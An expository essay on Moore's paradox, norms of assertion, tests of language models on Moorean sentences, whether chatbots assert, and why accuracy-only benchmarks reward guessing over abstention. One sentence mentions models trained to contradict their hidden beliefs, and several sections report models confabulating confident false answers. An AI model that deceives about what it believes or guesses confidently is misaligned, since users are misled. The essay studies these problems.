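"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, because it often rains without a particular person believing it, yet nobody can sensibly say it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942, and the puzzle they pose is called Moore's paradox. Saying the same thing about someone else ("It is raining, but Robin doesn't believe that it is") or about the past is not odd. To see what is wrong with Moore's sentence, a model has to notice that the speaker conveys a belief merely by saying that it is raining, whereas in KaBLE the user states a belief outright and the model has to report it.

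### Why the sentence is absurd

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore's own explanation is that speakers imply that they believe what they assert, without asserting that they believe it. In asserting the first half of the sentence, the speaker implies that she has a belief, which she then denies having in the second half. What she says conflicts with what she implies by saying it, so the sentence itself contains no contradiction.

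Later philosophers tried to state exactly what a speaker needs in order to assert something properly. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing and asserting*, treats this as a search for the rules that make an utterance an assertion, as the rules of chess make moving pieces on a board a game of chess. Philosophers call such a rule a norm of assertion. Three candidates matter here:

- the belief norm: assert only what you believe;
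- the justification norm: assert only what you have good grounds for;
- the knowledge norm: assert only what you know.

Williamson defends the knowledge norm, which rules out Moore's sentence in every case. Suppose a woman knew both that it was raining and that she didn't believe it. She would have to believe that it was raining, because knowing something requires believing it. But she would also have to not believe it, because nobody can know a falsehood. She can't do both, so she can't know the whole sentence.

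The belief norm explains the absurdity almost as well, since only someone mistaken about her own beliefs could believe both halves of the sentence. But "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" also sounds absurd, and the belief norm doesn't explain why, because a person can consistently believe something while admitting that she doesn't know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists further evidence for the knowledge norm. "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any flat statement, even though the speaker never claimed to know. Many people think it improper to say flatly that a lottery ticket will lose, however large the lottery, and a natural explanation is that nobody knows it yet. "I don't know" is also a normal answer to "Is it raining?", even though the question is about the weather, not the person answering. By the knowledge norm, DeepSeek-V3 should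 have abstained on Kalai's birthday, and a flat "15 June" would have been improper even if the guess had happened to be correct.

Critics object that the knowledge norm is too strict. Someone who asserts a claim on excellent evidence, but is wrong through bad luck, hardly seems to have done anything improper. Williamson's side replies that she broke the rule but has a good excuse. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, also argues against the norm, using cases of what she calls selfless assertion, in which a speaker has strong evidence for a claim and appreciates its strength but, for reasons unrelated to that evidence, doesn't believe it. Lackey sees nothing wrong with her asserting it anyway. On Lackey's view, it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, but she need not believe it.

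This makes Moore's sentence harder to explain, because a selfless speaker could have good grounds for both halves. McGlynn (2008) describes Lackey's solution, a second norm against assertions that the speaker can reasonably expect to mislead. That norm excludes Moorean sentences, but only because of their likely effect on listeners. Other philosophers doubt that one standard fits every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes proposals that some contexts require knowledge and others only justified belief. Such a proposal would suit the host who half remembered making a curry without cheese.

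### Twelve models judge Robin's sentence

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They used four models from the Qwen3.5 family, four from K2-Horizon, three from Gemma 4, and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. From 200 short propositions such as "The side gate is closed", they built three kinds of sentence:

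- coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay";
- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that";
- contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't".

The prompt told the model that Robin had sincerely made the statement, then asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, Moorean sentences less often and contradictions least often. Haiku with reasoning was the only exception to this order, which is also the order people give in this task. Ratings from 1 to 7 gave similar results.

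Reasoning lowered acceptance of Moorean sentences in every model family. With reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku usually rejected them, but the K2 and Gemma models still accepted them about half the time. K2 and Gemma treated Moorean sentences as worse than coherent ones, which is a weaker result than treating them as absurd.

A model could have memorised that strings ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested three versions that reworded the second half of the sentence and two that put harmless material between the halves. For example, Robin might say that the side gate and the back gate are both closed, then deny believing the claim about the side gate. No model family accepted the changed versions more often than the original, but a few individual models did. Gemma 4 31B and Haiku, both without reasoning, were more willing to accept "but I don't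 think it is". The researchers suggest that the models may have read this as "I think it isn't", but "The gate is closed, but I think it isn't" is just as absurd, so the exception remains unexplained.

They then put the same words in a new prompt, where a teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has the sentence "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". This makes sense because she is reading the first half aloud, not claiming that it's true. The table shows how much this setting changed the share of "Yes" answers, in percentage points. In the last row, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the first half is her own claim and isn't on the worksheet.

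| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, first half not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

With reasoning, the classroom setting made only the sentence that Robin was reading acceptable to the models. Without reasoning, the models judged everything somewhat more favorably in the classroom, so perhaps 10 to 15 of the 40 points come from the setting itself. The rest still depends on whether Robin is asserting the sentence or reading it.

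However, the models could have learned all of this from texts about the paradox. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and the exception for reading aloud is also in the philosophical literature.

### The skywalk

To find out whether the models reason about the speaker, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework. It describes a speaker who picks words to suit her situation and a listener who works back from the words to the situation. Their illustration is a glass skywalk. Robin has good evidence that it is safe, but it looks so dangerous that she believes it isn't. What she may say depends on the norm:

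| Norm | "It is safe" | "It is not safe" | "It is safe, but I don't believe it is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No | Yes | No |
| Justification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | No | No | No |

The study compared the models with the first two norms. In the framework, the probability that a speaker in state s chooses utterance u is

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

where A is 1 if the norm permits the utterance and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of states in which the utterance is literally true. Dividing by N favours more informative sentences. A listener who hears u then applies Bayes' rule:

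L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

where P(s) is how likely the state was beforehand. In a simplified version with four states, "It is safe" is true in three and the Moorean sentence in two. Under the justification norm, Robin is therefore one and a half times as likely to choose the Moorean sentence as the plain one (1/2 against 1/3), and a listener who hears it should consider that she may be in this state. Under the belief norm, A is 0 for the Moorean sentence, so the listener should rule the state out.

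The test had 12 states that Robin could be in, including ignorance, conflicting evidence, reading aloud, teasing a friend and a slip of the tongue. For each state, a model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. These ratings are the model's "speaker". In separate prompts, the model was given a sentence and rated how likely Robin was to be in each state. These ratings are its "listener". If the model judges sentences by reasoning about speakers, its listener ratings should be consistent with its speaker ratings.

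The speakers of the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models agreed best with the belief norm. In the skywalk state, nearly every model's speaker could say that the skywalk is not safe, which she believes despite her evidence. All the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku speakers except the smallest Qwen model's also ruled out the Moorean sentence in that state. When K2 reasoned, it agreed equally well with both norms, and three of its four speakers allowed the Moorean sentence.

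But when the same Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models were given the Moorean sentence, most of them treated the skywalk state as a possible explanation, even though by their own ratings Robin wouldn't say the sentence in that state. Zheng and colleagues call this a false positive. Depending on the model family, the false positive rate was between .02 and .34 without reasoning and between .27 and .58 with it. The opposite error, rejecting the sentence in a state where the model's own speaker would use it, was less common and changed little with reasoning. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting had no mismatch in any state.

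The evidence for a belief norm is weaker than it looks, because the prompt was about what Robin was likely to say, not what it would be proper for her to say. People who think a skywalk is unsafe usually say so. A model that only predicted this would appear to follow the belief norm without having any view about proper assertion.

Some of the mismatch may also come from converting the ratings to yes or no. Models sometimes give a 1 to a sentence that Robin would never say, so the researchers treated probabilities below a cut-off as zero. The cut-off ranged from 4% to 15%, depending on the model. But small probabilities matter to a listener who already knows that the sentence was spoken. Suppose a model gives the Moorean sentence a 4% chance in the skywalk state and 0.5% in each of the other 11, and all the states are equally likely beforehand. A perfect Bayesian listener who heard the sentence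 would give the skywalk state a probability of 42%. With a cut-off above 4%, that 42% would count as a false positive, even though the listener reasoned correctly from the speaker's probabilities.

### A recalled rule

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. They base this partly on 1,741 passages of written reasoning, which another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, broke into steps and sorted. When the prompt gave no context, the models cited either Moore's paradox by name or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence, in 70% of the passages. When Robin was reading aloud or had doubts about something she had evidence for, the models usually found another reading that made the sentence acceptable, such as an inner conflict. None of the passages contained an argument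 from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert.

The conclusion draws too sharp a line. "Sincere assertion implies belief" is close to Moore's own explanation of the absurdity. A philosophy student who applied this principle to Robin would be reasoning about a speaker, even if she had learned it from a book. The mismatch between speakers and listeners is better evidence that the models don't apply the principle consistently. This evidence would be stronger with a human comparison, since people might also fail to match their own predictions on such unusual sentences.

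The correct answer in the skywalk state is also disputed. Haiku cited the rule every time in this state and rejected the sentence in about half the cases. Zheng and colleagues count those rejections as mistakes because the justification norm permits the sentence. The belief and knowledge norms forbid it, as does Lackey's second norm if Robin can expect to mislead people. Haiku's rejections also fit its own speaker, which ruled the sentence out.

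Zheng and colleagues acknowledge narrower limits to the study. All the sentences are in English and follow a few templates. The speaker and listener results are based on ratings, and a model's written reasoning needn't reflect the computation that produced its answer. The open models have at most 36 billion parameters, and larger proprietary models may behave differently.

### Whether chatbots assert at all

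If a chatbot produces sentences without asserting them, as Robin does with her classroom worksheet, then "The capital of France is Paris, but I don't believe that" should sound no odder from a chatbot than from her. Most users would probably find it bizarre from a chatbot, so either chatbots do something close to asserting, or users treat them as if they did.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for, and helps explain why people keep using them. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and telling stories. False sentences are not a problem in a story, so calling an output a confabulation assumes that it presents something as fact. Third, advanced chatbots often defend their statements when challenged, give reasons for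 them and withdraw them when someone shows they are unsupported, as Robert Brandom's account of assertion requires of speakers.

One of the critics they answer, Reto Gubelmann, argues that speaking is a kind of action, that actions need intentions and that language models have none. His test is whether, if ChatGPT gave useless advice on hunting deer, it would make sense to ask if it had malfunctioned or had misled the hunter on purpose to protect the deer. The question would make sense only if protecting the deer were ChatGPT's own goal and not another restriction added by its developers. Cooney's models, which he trained to contradict their hidden beliefs, seem to meet half of this condition, because their false answers differ from ordinary mistakes but the goal behind them came from the training. So the disagreement is largely about where a goal must come from to count as the system's own.

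Another objection is that chatbots may have nothing to lose by being wrong. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that others must be able to sanction it for getting things wrong. According to Williams and Bayne, sanctioning requires that people can keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Fine-tuned chatbots may meet the first two conditions, because human ratings of their answers shape their later behaviour. But so would a thermometer that recalibrated itself when enough people pressed a button marked "wrong", and nobody thinks such a thermometer asserts anything. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for current chatbots, since that would probably require them to be conscious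 or to care about something.

Others object that assertion requires tracking what listeners think. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that understanding minds means understanding causes, and that language models can't do this. The mismatch between speakers and listeners in Zheng and colleagues' study somewhat supports this objection. Williams and Bayne reply that the standard may be too high even for adults, who often rely on cruder shortcuts in conversation.

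Other accounts try to explain why chatbots appear to make assertions without accepting that they do. One treats the chatbot as a messenger, like a girl whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. But nobody composed or approved the particular sentence "15 June", so it is not obvious whose message it is. Mallory (2023) holds that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks, and that they can still learn from the game as they learn from a scientific model. This would explain why a Moorean sentence from a chatbot sounds wrong, because the character would be contradicting itself. Williams and Bayne object that this view gives chatbots the same status as pocket calculators.

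They argue that chatbots are proto-asserters. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today partly meets the requirements for assertion, and there need be no exact day on which she starts to assert. Similarly, they argue, chatbots may partly understand their words and the norms of assertion. As evidence that chatbots have something like belief, they cite Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, though this evidence is limited. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this middle position fairly well, since the models responded to the difference between asserting and reading but applied the norm unevenly.

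The middle position doesn't settle who is responsible for a false statement. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

### "X" and "I believe X" from a model

In the tests with Robin, even the "speaker" is the model's prediction of what Robin would say, so the tests can't show whether the model's own flat answers differ from its hedged ones. By Moore's reasoning, "It is 15 June" and "I believe it is 15 June" both convey a belief. They differ in how far the speaker vouches for the date. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who says "p" and then, when challenged, says only "I believe p" has retreated to a weaker claim. If a model used the words as people do, its measured confidence would be higher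 for its flat answers than for its hedged ones.

This is easy to state as an experiment:

1. Let the model answer factual questions in its own words, and mark which answers contain a hedge.
2. Measure its confidence separately, for example by how often repeated answers agree in meaning.
3. Compare the measured confidence of hedged and flat answers.

A comparison of a model's wording with its confidence has to leave out whether its answers are correct. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time and states it without hedging is wrong, but its wording matches its confidence. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai without hedging any of them, its wording expressed more confidence than its inconsistent answers supported, though that is only one question.

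Even when researchers ask a model to hedge, its hedges only loosely match its token probabilities. Those probabilities explained little of Gemma 3's choice among Kumaran's ten confidence phrases. But such phrases did predict fairly well whether a model would stand by its answer, which is also part of what a hedge conveys.

The phrase a model chooses on request may not show how it uses "I believe" unprompted. Post-training could teach a model to write "I believe" out of politeness or caution, whatever its confidence. The hedge's position could also matter, since "I believe" can go at the start, middle or end of an English sentence ("John is in his office, I believe"). A model writes from left to right, so it writes an opening hedge before the answer, whereas a closing hedge can depend on the answer. In Gemma 4, the signal for whether the model would stand by its answer was much stronger just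 after the answer than at the end of the question. If hedges draw on the same signal, closing hedges should reflect a model's confidence more accurately than opening ones.

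## Why tests that count only right answers encourage guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model largely by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give no credit for "I don't know". In a paper released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why confabulation persists. They argue that pretraining makes some false answers almost unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards favour models that keep guessing.

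The *Nature* article begins with an example. In November 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

### Writing valid statements and recognising them

A model that writes only valid statements must give them a high probability and false ones a low probability, so its probabilities would separate the two. If they separate them poorly, the model must also be generating errors. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate.

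They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so bad data can't be what produces the result. Then they define a classification task called "Is it valid?" (IIV). Half of its examples are valid texts, sampled as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A language model does this task by labelling a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any model,

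err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are:

- err, the probability that the model generates an error;
- err_iiv, the share of examples in the classification task that the model gets wrong;
- |V|/|E|, the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right;
- δ, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

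Kalai's birthday shows how the bound works. Suppose the training text never mentions it, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model labels them all as errors. Only the true date is mislabeled, but it makes up half of the classification task, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365. If the model had learned the date and given it all the probability, err_iiv would be 0 and the bound would allow an error rate of zero.

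The factor of 2 arises because each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the task's examples. A model that labels an error valid gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the task. Valid texts below the cut-off also imply errors, but less directly. If δ is small, the model gives the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Each of these texts has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors far outnumber valid texts, so most of that total goes to errors.

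A model that responded "I don't know" to everything would never make an error. The bound allows this because such a model gives that phrase far more probability than the training text does, which makes δ large. Next-word prediction pushes δ towards zero, which is consistent with GPT-4's good calibration before reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, but post-training can raise δ enough that the bound no longer implies errors.

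Kalai and colleagues say that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities should no longer match those of its training text. Its confidence in its answers could still be well calibrated in the usual sense.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts like these is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data.

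Suppose a training set mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Well-known people who each appear several times account for 800 of the mentions, and 200 other people appear once each. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the person in it does not appear in the other 999. So a new mention also has about a 20% chance of being about someone absent from the training set. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, which Kalai and colleagues define as the chance that a new example was not in the sample. Estimating it from items seen once goes back to Alan Turing.

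The model has no information about the absent people, so a guessed date is wrong 364 times out of 365. If the model gives a date whenever the training text would, it will be wrong on about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of birthday questions. The people who appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, so memorising all their birthdays would not lower this error rate.

The full theorem includes corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

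err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of the N training examples that are one-off facts, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If sr is 20%, m is 364 and δ is 0, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is 18% for 100 million training examples but only 7.7% for a million. For the 1,000 mentions above, it gives no useful bound. The rule that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% errors is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. The approximation is close, because the researchers also prove that an efficient learning method can get an error rate almost as low as the bound.

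Country capitals appear many times in training data, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles should also rarely appear only once, because authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and publication servers, yet models often invent them. When Kalai and colleagues asked a chatbot for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

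"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes some errors to the model being a poor fit for the task. The clearest example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the trigram model can't tell them apart and must get at least half of the continuations wrong, however much text it learns from. Modern models have similar trouble counting letters because they read tokens instead of letters.

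The theory assumes that every fact has a single wording and that the training questions resemble those users ask. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

### A guess always scores at least as well

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain on everything it hasn't learned, but developers might not want this because it can lower the model's test scores. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0. Even a blind guess at Kalai's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker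 believes about the answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten tests from popular leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there a guess may score higher than admitting uncertainty. Its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 out of 10 for a response that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, reports calibration error next to accuracy. Reporting it doesn't solve the problem, because a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

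OpenAI's own models illustrate what accuracy leaves out. The researchers ran two of them on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions, with no instructions about scoring:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of a tenth of a point per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower score at first was therefore due to abstaining rather than to being less able to answer correctly.

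The same figures show why a "hallucination rate" means little without its denominator. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers make up 20.8% of all questions, 57% of the questions it answered, and 25% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. For o4-mini, the shares are 76.8%, 79% and 97%. The last measure is how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, which is closest to the definition of confabulation. But it can mislead a user who wants to know how often an answer will be wrong. A model that got 99% of questions right and guessed wrongly on the remaining 1% would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

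### The penalty that makes 75% the threshold

Exams that want to discourage guessing subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A test-taker whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

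L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, compared with 0.6 under plain accuracy. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is still worth giving. The penalties for thresholds of 50% and 90% are 1 and 9.

The examiner can get the same behaviour without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, abstaining earns 0.75 points, so it is the better choice when an answer is less than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiments because it is easier to understand.

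They acknowledge that none of this is new. Developers can also build such penalties into the rewards used in training. Choosing L is difficult because some errors matter more than others. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people an elevator can carry could do a lot. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't quantify the differences. A model that doesn't know the penalty has to guess it, and if its guess differs from the value the examiner chose, it will lose points even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

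Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A good model should then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain more as the penalty rises. They want developers to add these rules to the main existing tests, and say in the preprint that creating more special tests for hallucination would not be enough, because the established tests dominate the leaderboards and would continue to reward guessing.

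### Four models on SimpleQA

The *Nature* article tests whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a consistency check that reduces confabulation. In this check, a model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The researchers ran the check on four leading models, again with SimpleQA. The first two columns of results in the table come from questions with no stated rule. The article reports accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1, and subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The last column gives the score when the question stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

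| Model | Right / wrong | Right / wrong with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero.

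The rule for a penalty of zero is never to abstain, so for that case the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The resulting gain in accuracy, of 1 or 2 points, shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it has nothing to do with abstaining. The original check also raised every model's score when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it in the question, so penalising errors was enough to favour the check.

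Stating the rule changed how the models answered. Without the check, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the rule, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding many right answers.

The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

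### Whether abstention follows the stated threshold

A model that abstains more when the question mentions a threshold may be following the number, or it may only be responding to the suggestion that abstaining is allowed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguishes these two explanations. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,000 short factual questions, stating the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording at several thresholds. On half of the questions, Moon also tested an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

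At a threshold of 75%, adding that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should raise it. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which they could not do if they were acting on a fixed estimate of their chance of being right. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for the least consistent version.

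The models might have failed because they had no good estimate of their own accuracy, so Moon gave them one. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer and gave only the numbers, so the models found the rule somewhat easier to apply in the abstract than to their own answers. Some models also considered their own view of the answer alongside the stated probability, which would lower the score even for a model that understood the rule.

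Model size may explain part of the difference between these results and those in *Nature*, where models abstained more at higher thresholds, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models Moon tried, did much better at comparing the two numbers, scoring 0.46, yet its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points between thresholds of 50% and 90%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, but Moon points out that it still abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Those questions had four options, so even a blind guess would have been right 25% of the time.

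In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs much more drastically. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to learn whether it had withheld a wrong answer or a right one.

If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (β + γ)/(R + β). This formula gives the second column of the table.

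| Announced payoff for right / wrong / abstaining | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 78% | 68% |

GPT-5 mini withheld no more wrong answers when the penalty for errors rose from 1 to 100, although it should have withheld nearly everything it wasn't certain of. A reward of 40 for abstaining did make it abstain more, but it should then have abstained every time, since a right answer earned only 1 point. The model seems to have responded to how attractive abstaining sounded, without calculating when answering would score better.

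Changing the threshold had no effect on Moon's models, although in Kalai and colleagues' wording the threshold is also a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than the exact amount. The rewards in Moon's study also varied only between 0.5 and 0.99, while Zong and colleagues multiplied theirs by a hundred.

### Better prompts or an outside threshold

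Zong and colleagues designed their prompt to make abstention more selective. It includes the payoffs, a request for the model's confidence, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The principles draw on the knowledge norm of assertion.

With all three parts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, withholding many right answers along with the wrong ones. Estimating its confidence as a number apparently helped it choose which questions to decline.

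The paper measures the quality of abstention as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. It reports that the full prompt improved this by 28.7% over the best alternative, which was to let the model answer everything, collect its stated confidence and withhold the least confident answers. The 28.7% averages a gain of 78% for Llama 3 8B, a gain of 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, which did slightly better with the alternative.

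Moon tried a similar approach with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. The model always answered, and a program then compared a corrected version of P(True) with the threshold to decide whether to let the answer through. Raising the threshold could therefore never increase the number of answers let through. On average, the program let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, and 71% of those were right. At 75% it let through 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 90% it let through 4%, of which 89% were right.

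The outside threshold clearly improved the score over the "I abstain" line at 50%. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90% it was tiny. The method also needs answers that have already been marked and that resemble the new ones. When Moon fitted the correction to TriviaQA questions and applied it to PopQA, the scores at a threshold of 75% were worse than if the program had withheld every answer.

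### The cost of abstaining

Users may not want a model that often says "I don't know". When Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it could say so if it was uncertain, it answered only 29% of the PopQA questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of them. A developer who released such a chatbot could lose users to a competitor whose chatbot guesses, and no change to the leaderboards would remove that incentive. This argument is plausible but untested by these studies, which measured scores and not what users prefer.

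In theory, the penalty for wrong answers can be set to suit what different people want. Someone trying to remember a film title can check a doubtful suggestion in seconds, so a low confidence threshold suits them, while someone asking about a drug dose needs a high one. But people seldom state a threshold when they ask a question, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without stated rules are more realistic in this respect. A model could follow stated scoring rules perfectly and still abstain too often or too rarely in ordinary conversation, where it has to judge the stakes itself.

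Tests that count only right answers also don't give credit for hedging, as in "I would guess 15 June". Hedging would often be more useful than abstaining, because it gives the user the information with a warning. Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to adapt tests to reward hedging.

### Causes other than incentives

InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that not everyone agrees on what hallucinations are. The first bound doesn't depend on that definition, because it holds for any division of texts into valid ones and errors. It therefore covers grammatical mistakes as well as invented birthdays, and explains errors in general but not what distinguishes confabulation from other errors.

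Other researchers emphasize other causes. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* divides the causes of hallucination into badly constructed prompts and features of the model, including its architecture, its training data and the way it generates text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points to research on biased training data and on how models choose the next token. Kalai and colleagues' account allows for poor models and bad data, so it is compatible with these causes, but better scoring would not remove them.

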